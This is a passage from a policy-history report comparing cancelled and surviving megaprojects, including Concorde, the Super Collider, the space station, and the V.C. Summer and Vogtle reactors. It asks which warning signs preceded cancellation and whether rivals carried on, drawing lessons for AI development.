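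President Carter tried to stop the breeder reactor project in 1977 because he feared that a trade in plutonium would help other countries make nuclear weapons. Congress kept funding it, President Reagan supported it, and Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate majority leader, protected it. Environmental groups and conservatives who wanted to cut spending campaigned together against it, much as economists of the left and right had opposed the supersonic airliner. On October 26, 1983, the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding. By then the government had spent more than $1 billion, and the project's supporters could no longer show that anyone would need a breeder soon.

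### A changing image and new decision-makers

For two decades a small group of people made most of the decisions about nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote the rules and promoted the industry, and a single congressional body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the commission and usually pressed it to build faster. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones measured how this arrangement broke down in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They coded the titles of magazine articles on nuclear power as favourable or unfavourable, counted congressional hearings on the subject, and recorded which committees held the hearings and how critical they were.

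Coverage of nuclear power was mostly favourable in the 1950s and early 1960s, and turned mostly critical around the end of the 1960s. As the tone changed, Congress held more hearings, more committees took part, and the hearings became more critical. Baumgartner and Jones argue that bad publicity gave outsiders a reason to claim a say over nuclear power, and that once they had a say, they raised problems that produced more bad publicity.

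In the 1970s the courts, Congress and the states each gave opponents new ways to block reactors. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission must consider all of a reactor's environmental effects, including the warm water it discharged, before granting a licence. Congress split the Commission in 1974, giving its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. California passed a law in 1976 that barred new nuclear plants until the problem of waste was solved.

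Publicity and politics changed together, but the measurements don't show which changed first or how much either mattered to the utilities. Reactor orders peaked in 1973, several years after press coverage had turned negative. If bad publicity hurt the industry, it probably did so mainly through new rules and lawsuits that caused delays and raised costs.

### How much was regulation to blame?

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, argues that regulators made American nuclear power too expensive to compete. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts considers rule changes during construction especially damaging because builders had to redo finished work. It estimates that cheaper nuclear power could save the country about $16 billion a year compared with coal, but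 very little compared with natural gas.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from two reactors that a Florida utility built at the same site. The company intended St. Lucie 2 to be identical to St. Lucie 1 apart from regulatory changes and some improvements in how it managed construction. After adjusting for inflation, the second reactor, finished in 1983, cost about 50 percent more than the first, finished in 1976.

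But utilities blamed regulation for only 38 of the 100 cancellations in the 1983 study, and never as the sole cause. They cited lower forecasts of demand for 52 and trouble raising money for 44. The counts don't show which cause was decisive when a cancellation had several. Utilities also had a reason to emphasise regulation, since blaming it was less embarrassing than admitting a bad forecast. The agency still took their complaint seriously, because new rules could raise costs and cause delays until a plant no longer made economic sense.

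The ninefold increase also overstates the effect of regulation. The Office of Technology Assessment removed inflation and interest from the figures and found that a typical plant finished in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity in 1982 dollars. The median plant due for completion between 1983 and 1987 was expected to cost $1,725, about four times as much. Costs in the later group ranged from $840 to $3,540 under the same federal regulator, so management and local conditions must have mattered a great deal.

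Some of the new rules addressed real faults. In 1971, tests suggested that the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown might not work as designed. Other problems emerged as utilities began running reactors several times larger than their earlier ones. Regulators might have handled these problems more efficiently, but part of the cost arose because utilities ordered large reactors before anyone had experience with them. Utilities also caused some of the delays by postponing construction when demand or money was short.

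AI Impacts concludes from such cases that political decisions can determine whether people use a technology. That is true of California's law and the six certificates that states denied. In most of the American cancellations, though, utilities were cutting their losses on plants they no longer needed or could not afford, rather than exercising restraint. Lighter regulation would probably have saved some reactors and made new ones more attractive when demand recovered. Instead, American builders started no new large reactors until 2013, at V.C. Summer in South Carolina and Vogtle in Georgia. But even with cheaper reactors, utilities whose sales were growing 2.6 percent a year would not have needed all the plants they had ordered for 7 percent growth.

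## Which warning signs came before cancellation, and which also appeared in projects that survived?

The airliner, the collider and many of the abandoned reactors ran far over budget before they ended. So did the first two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, which Georgia Power finished in 1987 and 1989. A timeline in Newsday puts their original estimate at $660 million and their final cost at $8.9 billion. A huge overrun was therefore not a reliable sign of coming cancellation, even though it preceded the cancellation of projects such as Shoreham.

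People who study only cancelled projects find overruns and delays in nearly every case and conclude that these lead to cancellation, without checking how often finished projects have them too. Statisticians call this error selection bias, because the pattern comes from how the researchers chose their cases.

Rising costs can precede almost every cancellation and still be a poor predictor of it, because they are also common in projects that survive. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 projects are cancelled, and that costs rise sharply in 19 of those 20 and in 72 of the 80 that are completed. Of the 91 projects with sharply rising costs, 19 are cancelled, or 21 percent, which is barely above the 20 percent rate for all projects. A less common sign can be more useful. If it appears in 12 of the cancelled projects and 16 of the completed ones, then 12 of the 28 projects that have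 it are cancelled, or 43 percent.

### Overrun rates and cancellation rates

Overruns are about as common among real megaprojects as in that example. Flyvbjerg estimated in 2014 that roughly one in ten stays on budget, one in ten stays on schedule and one in ten delivers the promised benefits. He multiplied these figures to conclude that about one in a thousand does all three. The multiplication assumes that a project on budget is no more likely than any other to finish on time, which is doubtful because delays cost money.

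Flyvbjerg has since built a much larger database. In an interview, his co-author Dan Gardner said it holds more than 16,000 projects of about 24 types, from computer systems to dams and the Olympic Games. A little under half came in on budget, 8.5 percent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered their benefits (Mind Tools, *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, 2023). The share on budget is much higher than one in ten, perhaps because the database includes many smaller projects. Some scholars cited in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* consider such tests too narrow, because a project's benefits can take decades to appear.

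The best figures on cancellation are for nuclear reactors, and the rate depends on whether the count starts at the order or at construction. By the end of 2003, American utilities had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered, or 48 percent. But construction had started on only 18 of the first 100 they cancelled. If construction started on every reactor that was not cancelled, then between 12 and 24 percent of the reactors that reached construction were later cancelled. The range is wide because some or all of the 24 later cancellations may also have come before construction.

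A second wave of American reactor plans did worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* (2017) counts 28 licence applications between 2007 and 2009. By August 2017, applicants had withdrawn or suspended 14, regulators had approved 12, and two were still under review. Utilities began building only four of the reactors and finished two, so half were cancelled after construction began, though four is a small sample.

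Comparable rates for American weapons and space programmes are harder to establish, because these programmes often change their names and designs. Congress ended NASA's Advanced Solid Rocket Motor in 1993, a clear cancellation. But NASA repeatedly cut back its planned Space Station Freedom, which then became part of the International Space Station. Researchers could count that history as one surviving project or as several abandoned designs and one finished station.

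### The space station and the collider

President Reagan announced the space station in 1984 as a laboratory for research in weightlessness, with a development cost of $8 billion. By early 1993, NASA's estimate had passed $35 billion. President Clinton told the agency to cut the cost of the next five years from $14.4 billion to at most $9 billion. NASA's cheapest design missed that target, but Clinton went ahead with a scaled-back station priced at $25 billion. An expert panel wanted 30 percent fewer managers and one main contractor instead of three. *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports these details.

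The station had the same kinds of trouble as the Super Collider, and its costs had grown faster. At a later discussion of the collider reported by the American Physical Society, a speaker named Kirk said he did not think the rising estimate had caused its cancellation, pointing out that other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still received the money to finish.

On June 23, 1993, the House voted 216 to 215 against removing nearly all of the space station's funding. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the collider. On June 28 it voted again to keep the station, this time by 220 to 196, a margin that surprised observers, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993).

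The same members voted on both projects a day apart, so the deficit and the mood of the House can't explain the difference. The station had 66 more supporters than the collider. A year earlier, before the 1992 election, it had 56 more, 237 to 181. Over that year the station lost 21 supporters and the collider lost 31. Budget-cutting hurt both, and the station survived mainly because it started with more support.

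Jobs were one source of that support. *Looking Back* (American Institute of Physics, 1993) attributes the different outcomes to the station's far larger and more widely spread employment. A spokesman for the collider laboratory complained that his project was big enough to be visible but did not support enough jobs to protect it. Representatives from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where companies did much of the station work, backed the station almost unanimously. But although California had two of the three main contractors, 18 of its 52 representatives voted to end the station. One of them, Anthony Beilenson, said many of his constituents worked on it.

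Another difference was that the International Space Station had major foreign partners. *Impact of International Cooperation for Sustaining Space-Science Programs* (2016) lists Japan, Canada and 11 members of the European Space Agency as the original partners, with Russia joining later. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) argues that agreements with these partners helped the station survive even though its scientific case was rather weak. Congress could cancel the Superconducting Super Collider without breaking a promise to any major partner. According to *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), European and Japanese representatives once asked whether they could still discuss that collider's design. The leader of the American delegation told them that the president had decided to build it and they could "join or leave it".

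The White House also worked harder for the station than for the collider. Vice President Al Gore lobbied members at the Capitol, and NASA's head made more than 100 calls in the 36 hours before the vote. Accounts of Clinton's efforts for the collider range from moderate pressure to almost none. Both Texas senators were Republicans who had attacked his economic plan, so he had less reason to call in favours for their project.

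The station's one-vote win is weak evidence that jobs and foreign partners saved it. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have gone the other way despite the same jobs and partners. The station and collider votes may also have affected each other. Congressional aides told the Los Angeles Times that the narrow result made it much more likely that the House would kill the collider the next day. Some members may have spared one project and then cut the other to show that they were serious about the deficit.

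CERN's Large Hadron Collider also survived, although its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb credit its survival partly to experienced managers and to CERN's council, where member governments usually decide by consensus. Consensus makes it hard for one unhappy government to end a project that the others want to keep, though it also makes projects hard to start. The council dealt with a large overrun in 2001, and the project never faced a yearly vote in a national parliament.

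### Two plants with the same reactor

In 2008 two groups of utilities signed contracts with Westinghouse for the same new reactor, the AP1000, with two to be built at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina and two at Vogtle. Westinghouse planned to have large sections of the reactors made in factories and assembled on site, which was supposed to make construction faster and cheaper. Both projects were already late when federal regulators licensed them in 2012, and problems with the factory-made sections slowed both in 2014.

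Westinghouse had agreed to fixed prices, so the owners seemed safe from most further overruns. But it filed for bankruptcy on March 29, 2017, which allowed it to drop those contracts. Each group of owners then had to decide whether to pay for the rest itself. Both were building the same design under the same federal regulator, when natural gas had become cheap and national electricity demand had been flat for a decade. These shared conditions can't explain why one group stopped and the other continued.

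#### V.C. Summer

South Carolina Electric & Gas owned 55 percent of the V.C. Summer project, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper owned the other 45 percent. Power Magazine's *SCANA, Santee Cooper Abandon V.C. Summer AP1000 Nuclear Units, Citing High Costs* reports that Santee Cooper based its decision to abandon the project largely on detailed cost and schedule data that emerged only after the bankruptcy. Based on that data, its share would cost $11.4 billion including interest, up from an original estimate of $6.5 billion. It had already spent $4.7 billion, so finishing would cost another $6.7 billion, slightly more than the original estimate for its entire share.

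The alternatives had also become cheaper. *Summer 2 and 3 Decision* (2017), a presentation by the utility Santee Cooper, reports that in 2008 traders expected gas to stay between $10 and $12 per million British thermal units through 2017. Prices fell sharply instead, and the utility concluded that a gas plant would produce much cheaper power than the unfinished reactors. The reactors would also open too late for a federal tax credit that required them to be running before 2021.

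Santee Cooper's board voted on July 31, 2017, to stop building the two reactors. Its partner, South Carolina Electric & Gas, had considered finishing one, but after the vote it abandoned both the same day. The project was about 64 percent complete, and the two companies had spent about $9 billion. Former executives of SCANA, the parent of South Carolina Electric & Gas, later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over concealing the delays, so outsiders looking for warning signs before 2017 would have seen only part of the trouble.

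#### Vogtle

Stan Wise, who chaired Georgia's utility commission, gave four reasons why Vogtle might be in a better position to continue. Daily Energy Insider lists them:

- Vogtle's costs would fall on three times as many customers.
- It had raised customers' rates by only 5 percent so far, compared with 18 percent for V.C. Summer.
- Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, had offered Vogtle's owners $3.7 billion to settle its guarantee, compared with $2.2 billion for V.C. Summer.
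- Four owners shared the cost of Vogtle, while V.C. Summer had two.

The first two points help explain why Georgia's regulators could tolerate another overrun. The Toshiba payment, however, was a poor reason to continue. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Public Service Commission stiffs Georgia Power customers, greenlights Plant Vogtle cost increases* pointed out that Vogtle's customers would benefit from the payment whether or not the reactors were finished. The money could therefore offset the loss from stopping as well as the cost of continuing.

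Vogtle also had federal loan guarantees, which V.C. Summer did not. The government promises to repay lenders if the owners can't, so lenders charge less interest. The Obama administration announced $8.33 billion in guarantees in 2010, and the total reached $12 billion in March 2019, according to the Department of Energy's *VOGTLE*.

Georgia's commission voted unanimously in December 2017 to let work continue, with conditions that reduced what Georgia Power could earn from the project. Power Magazine reported that Wise had said the commission would not itself decide to stop the project. Commissioner Tim Echols told Utility Dive that the decision reflected the $5 billion already spent and offered protection against higher gas prices or a future charge on carbon emissions. Of these, only the protection was a reason to continue. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the decision,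 noted that the approved price was about $1.5 billion above the commission staff's estimate of the project's break-even point.

Vogtle came closer to cancellation in 2018. Another cost increase of more than $1 billion triggered a vote among the owners, and the project could continue only if those holding at least 90 percent of it agreed. Georgia Power held 45.7 percent and two smaller owners held 22.7 and 1.6 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle owners vote to continue construction*. Oglethorpe Power, a company owned by electric cooperatives, held the remaining 30 percent, so it could stop the project by itself.

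Oglethorpe demanded a cap on its future costs. After Georgia's governor intervened, Georgia Power agreed to bear more of any later overruns, and Oglethorpe voted to continue. This is like offering a hesitant backer better terms to stop a collapse in the earlier example of 100 backers. Santee Cooper had similar power in South Carolina, but its partner did not persuade it to stay.

Vogtle's reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* reports a cost to the owners of $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion including the payment from Westinghouse's side. The original estimate was $14 billion, and it had risen to about $25 billion when regulators voted to continue, so they too underestimated the remaining cost. Georgia Power's construction costs were $10.2 billion, and regulators let it charge customers for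 $7.56 billion of that, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The company and its parent's shareholders bore the other $2.63 billion. Vogtle's completion doesn't show that finishing it was the better decision.

#### An attempt to restart V.C. Summer

South Carolina's abandoned reactors may still produce electricity. In December 2025 Santee Cooper, by then the sole owner of the unfinished units, signed a preliminary agreement with the investment firm Brookfield Asset Management. If Brookfield decides to build, it would pay Santee Cooper $2.7 billion, less than a third of what the original owners spent. Santee Cooper would aim to keep a quarter of the finished plant. A buyer doesn't have to recover the original owners' losses, so a project that was too expensive for them could still be worthwhile for the buyer.

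Work on the site began in February 2026 with cleaning, record checks and digital scans of the rooms, according to the Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *Fairfield Nuclear Project Update* (2026). Santee Cooper announced on June 30 that Brookfield had met its first milestones and was aiming for a final investment decision in the first quarter of 2028. World Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Company proposes 6.6 GW Kentucky project* (2026) reports that Brookfield and a developer called The Nuclear Company are forming a joint business to manage construction.

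Nobody has yet committed the money to finish the reactors. They also need new licences, because federal regulators ended the old ones in 2019 at the owners' request (American Nuclear Society, *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project*). Brookfield has applied to connect both reactors to the grid in 2031, 15 years after the first was originally due to open.

### Six signs in six programmes

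The table compares four programmes that ended or collapsed with two that survived. Each entry gives the year a sign became visible to outsiders and, in brackets, how many calendar years that was before the decision. For the survivors, the decisions are the 1993 House vote and the Georgia commission's 2017 vote. The cost column uses the first large rise in the expected total, because owners seldom publish the remaining cost separately. "Unclear" means there is no good date in the record.

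| Programme | Rising cost | Missed technical targets | Weaker demand | Rival gone or less threatening | Experts publicly divided | New veto point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, ended 1971 | 1967 (4) | 1968 (3) | 1969 (2) | 1969 (2) | 1969 (2) | 1970 (1) |
| Reactor orders, collapsed 1975 | 1974 (1) | 1971 (4) | 1973 (2) | None | Unclear | 1971 (4) |
| Super Collider, ended 1993 | 1989 (4) | 1988 (5) | No market | 1991 (2) | 1989 (4) | None |
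| V.C. Summer, ended 2017 | 2015 (2) | 2014 (3) | About 2007 (10) | None | Unclear | None |
| Space station, kept 1993 | By 1992 (1 or more) | By 1992 (1 or more) | No market | 1991 (2) | Unclear | None |
| Vogtle, kept 2017 | 2015 (2) | 2014 (3) | About 2007 (10) | None | 2017 (0) | 2018 (after the vote) |

Several entries are judgement calls. The airliner's market shrank in 1969, when the government promised that it would not fly at supersonic speed over land. Congress's agreement to hold a separate vote on the airliner is listed as a new veto point. The collider's cost entry refers to a press report that technical problems could add 30 percent to the cost. Its lost rival is the Soviet Union, which disappeared in 1991, although the physicists' main competitor was in Europe and still at work.

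Rising costs and missed targets appear in every row, so they don't separate the cancelled programmes from the survivors. Nor does it help to ask whether finishing would have cost more than the original estimate for the whole job. That was true of the collider and of Santee Cooper's share of V.C. Summer. But the House kept the space station even though NASA's cheapest plan for it would have cost more than $9 billion over the next five years alone, compared with an original $8 billion (before inflation) for all of its development.

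Technical trouble became visible three to five years before each of the four cancelled programmes ended, but it also appeared at Vogtle three years before regulators voted to continue. A late or over-budget AI data centre would therefore be weak evidence that its owners were about to abandon it.

Weakening demand and the loss of a rival also fail to distinguish the cancelled project from the survivor in each pair. Both power plants faced the same flat national market, and the collider and the space station lost the same Cold War rival. These changes may still have mattered, and slower growth in demand plainly helped end the reactor boom. The pairs show only that some projects can survive such changes.

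Expert disagreement seems to be a more useful warning sign, but mainly when the experts work in the project's own field or a neighbouring one and take their case to the people who vote on the project. Physicists did this with the collider, and Garwin and the economists did it with the airliner. At Vogtle, staff disagreed with the commissioners, who could overrule them. New veto points helped opponents of the airliner and the early reactors. The collider and V.C. Summer ended without new veto points because the House and Santee Cooper already had enough power to stop them.

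Within each pair, the surviving project differed most clearly in having someone able and willing to pay for the next overrun, and in giving backers who wanted to leave a reason to stay. Neither is among the six signs. At Vogtle, Georgia Power took on more of Oglethorpe's risk, while V.C. Summer's two owners could not agree to continue. The space station had foreign partners and a large workforce, but the Super Collider's promised foreign money never arrived.

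After a cancellation, this explanation is close to a truism, since any project stops when nobody will pay for it. It becomes a prediction if an observer asks beforehand who has promised to cover an overrun and what each backer would lose by leaving. Even then, a promise depends on whether the organisation that made it can keep it. Westinghouse's fixed-price commitments ended when it went bankrupt, and a court voided the guarantee behind two of Washington State's reactors.

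### What six cases can prove

A small table makes it easy to find patterns that mean nothing. Suppose a sign has no connection with cancellation and has a one-in-two chance of appearing in any project. The chance that it appears in all four cancelled programmes and neither survivor is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64.

That is unlikely for any one sign. But someone who checks 44 such signs, each independent of the others, has about an even chance of finding at least one that separates the two groups perfectly:

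1 − (63/64)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.50.

These histories suggest many possible reasons why some projects survived and others were cancelled, including the number of owners, the size of the customer base and the president's relations with the local senators. Vogtle and V.C. Summer differed in at least five ways that might have mattered. With only one completed plant and one cancelled plant to compare, nobody can tell which differences were decisive or whether the outcome depended on all of them.

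The cases are also a poor sample. The cancelled programmes are well known because they were expensive failures, and this report includes the two survivors because they were nearly cancelled. A better test would start with every large project begun in some period, record the warning signs as they appeared, and only then compare the outcomes. The federal list of 259 reactor orders comes closest, but it covers only one technology in one country.

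Still, a single counterexample can disprove a universal rule. The space station and Vogtle show that a project can survive large overruns and repeated technical failures. V.C. Summer shows that owners can still cancel a plant after spending $9 billion and building nearly two-thirds of it.

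## Did rivals carry on when one country stopped?

Rivals usually carried on, at least for a while, but most gained less than the race argument predicts. Stopping is a mistake only if a rival gains something that the country that stopped will miss, and keeps its lead long enough that this country can't buy the technology or restart its own work.

| What ended or stalled in the United States | Did rivals carry on? | What they gained | Has the United States returned? |
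|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961 | No, the Soviet Union stopped the same year | Nothing of military use | No |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Yes, Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Prestige and experience, at a heavy loss | Test aircraft only |
| New reactor orders, after 1978 | Yes, France and others | Low-carbon electricity | Yes, at Vogtle, late and over budget |
| Breeder reactor, 1983 | Yes, France, Russia, India and China | Experience, but little cheap power | A related reactor is planned |
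| Super Collider, 1993 | Yes, Europe | The Higgs boson and leadership of the field | As a partner in Europe's machine |

### Concorde and the Tu-144

Britain and France continued with Concorde for reasons that had little to do with what Congress decided. In November 1962 they signed a treaty that gave neither government a way to withdraw alone. Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964, short of money, and told Paris it wanted to reconsider. The government's lawyers warned that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice, and in January 1965 Britain agreed to go on.

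Concorde lost its only Western competitor when Congress ended the American supersonic airliner project in 1971. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, and other airlines did the same, although the race argument implies that orders should have followed the American cancellation. The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including six for development and testing. The only buyers, British Airways and Air France, took the other 14, five of them for token sums because nobody else wanted them.

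The two governments had expected development to cost about £160 million, but it cost more than £1 billion, and they never recovered the money. British Airways earned an operating profit on its Concordes for years, but only because taxpayers had already paid for the design. Both airlines retired the plane in 2003, after a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000 and demand weakened.

Najeeb Halaby's fear for American leadership in civil aviation did not come true. Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its 747, which was slower than Concorde but carried far more people. Concorde's defenders can fairly say that the project taught British and French companies to build airliners together, which later helped Airbus compete with Boeing. If so, Europe gained from learning to cooperate, which it could have done on a cheaper aircraft.

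The Soviet Union gained even less from its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, though the plane first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. One crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. The Soviet airline Aeroflot began carrying passengers on the Tu-144 between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977 and stopped the following June, after 55 passenger flights.

No rival's lead has kept the United States from returning to supersonic flight, which it could do whenever somebody was willing to pay. NASA and Boeing worked on a new airliner in the 1990s and dropped it. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, a private company in Colorado, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and that June President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land. NASA's X-59, which Lockheed Martin designed to soften the sonic boom to a thump,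 first flew in October 2025. Boom still has to build its airliner and show that it can make money, and the obstacles are much the same as they were at the time of the vote in Congress more than half a century ago.

### The collider in Europe

The Large Hadron Collider is the best evidence for the race argument. CERN's member governments approved it in December 1994, fourteen months after Congress ended the Super Collider, and put it in a tunnel they already had. On July 4, 2012, two teams there announced they had found the Higgs boson. Fermilab had shut down its own large collider the year before, so the centre of the field had moved to Europe.

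The United States lost the laboratory and the jobs and prestige that came with it, but its physicists could still take part in the research. In 1997 the American government agreed to contribute $531 million to the European machine and its detectors, about a quarter of what the country had already spent in Texas. American physicists formed one of the largest national groups in the experiments, and the teams published their results for everyone.

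Europe replaced only part of what Congress had cancelled. Physicists found the Higgs in proton collisions at 7 and 8 TeV, and the European collider has since reached 13.6 TeV. The Texas machine would have reached 40 TeV. Nobody has built a collider that powerful, so any particle that only such a machine could find remains undiscovered.

### Reactors in France, Germany and Italy

After the 1973 oil crisis, France decided to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power. According to AI Impacts, the government announced this programme, the Messmer Plan, without public or parliamentary debate. Protesters had much less success there than in neighbouring countries, and reactors came to supply about 70 percent of French electricity.

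In a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, between 70 and 80 percent of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy had closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. That figure is probably high, because it came from politicians arguing for a return to nuclear power. The government planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

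According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

Refusing nuclear power had disadvantages for these countries, but France's success didn't cause them. Italians would have faced the same disadvantages if France had never built a reactor, and they can buy electricity from French reactors. France's lead didn't enable it to stop Italy from reversing its decision, and in 2025 the Italian government approved a draft law to allow nuclear power again.

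Restarting can be expensive, however. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest cut the number of new plants around 1970. With fewer plants, builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply and safely. Even France lost practice during a long gap in construction. The reactor it began at Flamanville in 2007 was connected to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late.

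### Breeders without a uranium shortage

President Carter hoped that other countries would follow if America gave up breeder reactors, but they didn't. France connected a full-sized breeder, Superphénix, to the grid in 1986, but it was out of service for most of its life, and the government decided in 1997 to close it. India began building a 500-megawatt breeder in 2004, expecting to finish in 2010, and started loading the fuel in 2024.

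Russia has done best, with one large breeder reactor in operation since 1980 and another since 2016. China has run a small one since 2011 and began building a much larger one in 2017. But because the expected uranium shortage never came, Russia's lead has brought it experience and some export business rather than cheap electricity. American officials worry that China's breeders could produce plutonium for weapons. That would be a more serious advantage, though China can make weapons plutonium in other ways.

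In 2024 the American company TerraPower broke ground in Wyoming on a reactor that will be cooled by liquid sodium, like most breeder reactors, but will not breed fuel. The United States could return to much of the technology after forty years, as it could with supersonic flight.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The race argument had the most influence, on the least evidence, in the US programme to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission worked on it from 1946 to 1961. The bomber could have stayed in the air for days without refuelling. GAO put the total cost at $1,040 million, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

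#### Two engines and a heavy shield

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and pushes it out the back. General Electric wanted to heat the air by sending it straight through the reactor. This was simple, but air carries heat poorly, so the reactor and its shield had to be large. Pratt & Whitney proposed using liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine. That allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter shield, but nobody had ever run a reactor with the coolant the company chose.

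The shield was the hardest part, because an aircraft can't carry the thick concrete that protects people at a power station. Between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force flew a modified B-36 bomber 47 times with a small working reactor on board, which supplied no thrust. The crew sat in a 12-ton compartment of lead and rubber, and a second plane followed with a platoon of Marines, ready to parachute down and guard the wreck if the bomber crashed.

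General Electric ran jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground in Idaho. But in 1957 two Air Force review groups reported that nobody could yet build the aircraft the service had specified. A safety committee said test flights should take place over the ocean.

#### The gap that wasn't there

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked President Eisenhower to speed up the nuclear-powered aircraft programme. They wanted an early flight, although according to the Idaho National Laboratory, the committee did not expect the first plane to be fit for combat. Eisenhower refused in February 1958 because he thought rushing to fly something would take effort away from building a useful aircraft.

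*Swallow and Caspian Sea* (Garthoff, 2016) traces what American intelligence agencies believed about a Soviet nuclear aircraft. In November 1957 they had "no positive evidence" of research aimed at one, but thought it was probably under way. In 1958 the intelligence chief of the Air Force, which was asking for money to build an American nuclear aircraft, added dissenting notes to two secret estimates, suggesting that a Soviet one might already be flying.

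By November 27, 1958, the Defense Department had turned down the Air Force's request to pay for flight tests. Four days later, the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber near Moscow. It printed drawings and dimensions and, in an editorial, blamed the "technical timidity" and "penny-pinching" of American leaders. According to Ingenium, Senator Dennis Chávez promised that Congress would fund an American atomic bomber in full if Eisenhower asked for one.

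The story that a Soviet bomber had flown on nuclear power was false. The bomber was real, and Western analysts called it Bounder, but it had ordinary engines and did not fly until October 1959. Eisenhower told reporters on December 10, 1958, that there was "absolutely no intelligence, no reliable evidence of any kind" for the claim, according to the American Presidency Project. The magazine's editor later said that whether the plane had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", because the United States was falling behind anyway. A supporter who reasons this way can keep making the race argument whatever the facts about the rival are.

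Aviation Week's *1958* later described the story as a hoax that helped to extend funding for a few more years, but GAO's record suggests a smaller effect. The Defense Department didn't reverse its refusal, and in July 1959 it put off flight tests again. According to Garthoff, the programme's supporters had already blocked a move to cancel it outright in 1958, during the general alarm after Sputnik. The wider fear of Soviet technology did more to keep the programme going than any one article, though the false report probably helped supporters defend a programme they could not expand.

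The hurry also damaged the programme. The Pentagon's research director concluded in July 1959 that most of the $900 million spent so far had gone on short cuts to an early flight, and only a small fraction on a reactor good enough for a useful plane. Flight was still at least four years away, with an engine that could "just barely fly".

President Kennedy ended the US nuclear-powered aircraft programme on March 28, 1961. He said that a useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that a first flight would cost at least another $1 billion. By then long-range missiles could do the bomber's job.

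#### What the Soviets had

The Soviet Union did have a programme, and the American one had encouraged it. Soviet intelligence learned of a B-36 test flight in December 1955 and took it as a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber. Soviet designers, who had been studying the idea since 1952 without much urgency, then got serious support. They put a reactor in a modified Tu-95 bomber and flew it in the summer of 1961, after Kennedy had cancelled the American programme. The reactor, like the American one, provided no thrust. The engineers found the shielding problem just as hard as the Americans had, and Soviet leaders cancelled the work that year.

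Each side spent more because it saw, or imagined, the other's test aircraft. Garthoff also found that American estimates of the Soviet effort followed doubts about the American programme more closely than new information about the Soviet one. When Washington lost interest in its own plane, it also came to see a Soviet plane as less likely.

Russia later applied the idea to a missile. In October 2025 it announced that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres. A missile has no crew, so it does not need the heavy shield that made both bombers impractical.

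### Ending a programme and ending a technology

Congress ended the American supersonic airliner with one vote. Supersonic passenger flights did not end worldwide until 32 years later, after decisions by several governments and airlines. The knowledge of how to build these planes survived, which is why the company Boom can now try to build another.

A government or company can end its own programme alone, but ending a technology requires everyone who can build it to agree, or at least make matching decisions, and to keep renewing them. Ending one large programme can still change how much of a technology the world gets, and how soon, though people who call AI inevitable often argue that stopping one programme is pointless because ending the technology is so hard. The American airliner programme had been heading towards a fleet of hundreds of planes when it ended in 1971. After that, the world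 got 14 Concordes in regular service.

### How researchers have studied restraint

None of these programmes is a clear example of restraint. The nuclear bomber, for instance, may never have been feasible, and the airliner would probably have lost money. Two research efforts have looked for better examples.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked at a wider range of cases. His Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) covers technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never pursued, for almost any reason. His cases include the nuclear-powered aircraft, a proposed Soviet computer network, and radiological weapons that three countries gave up. He also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Maas has said his working list has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis.

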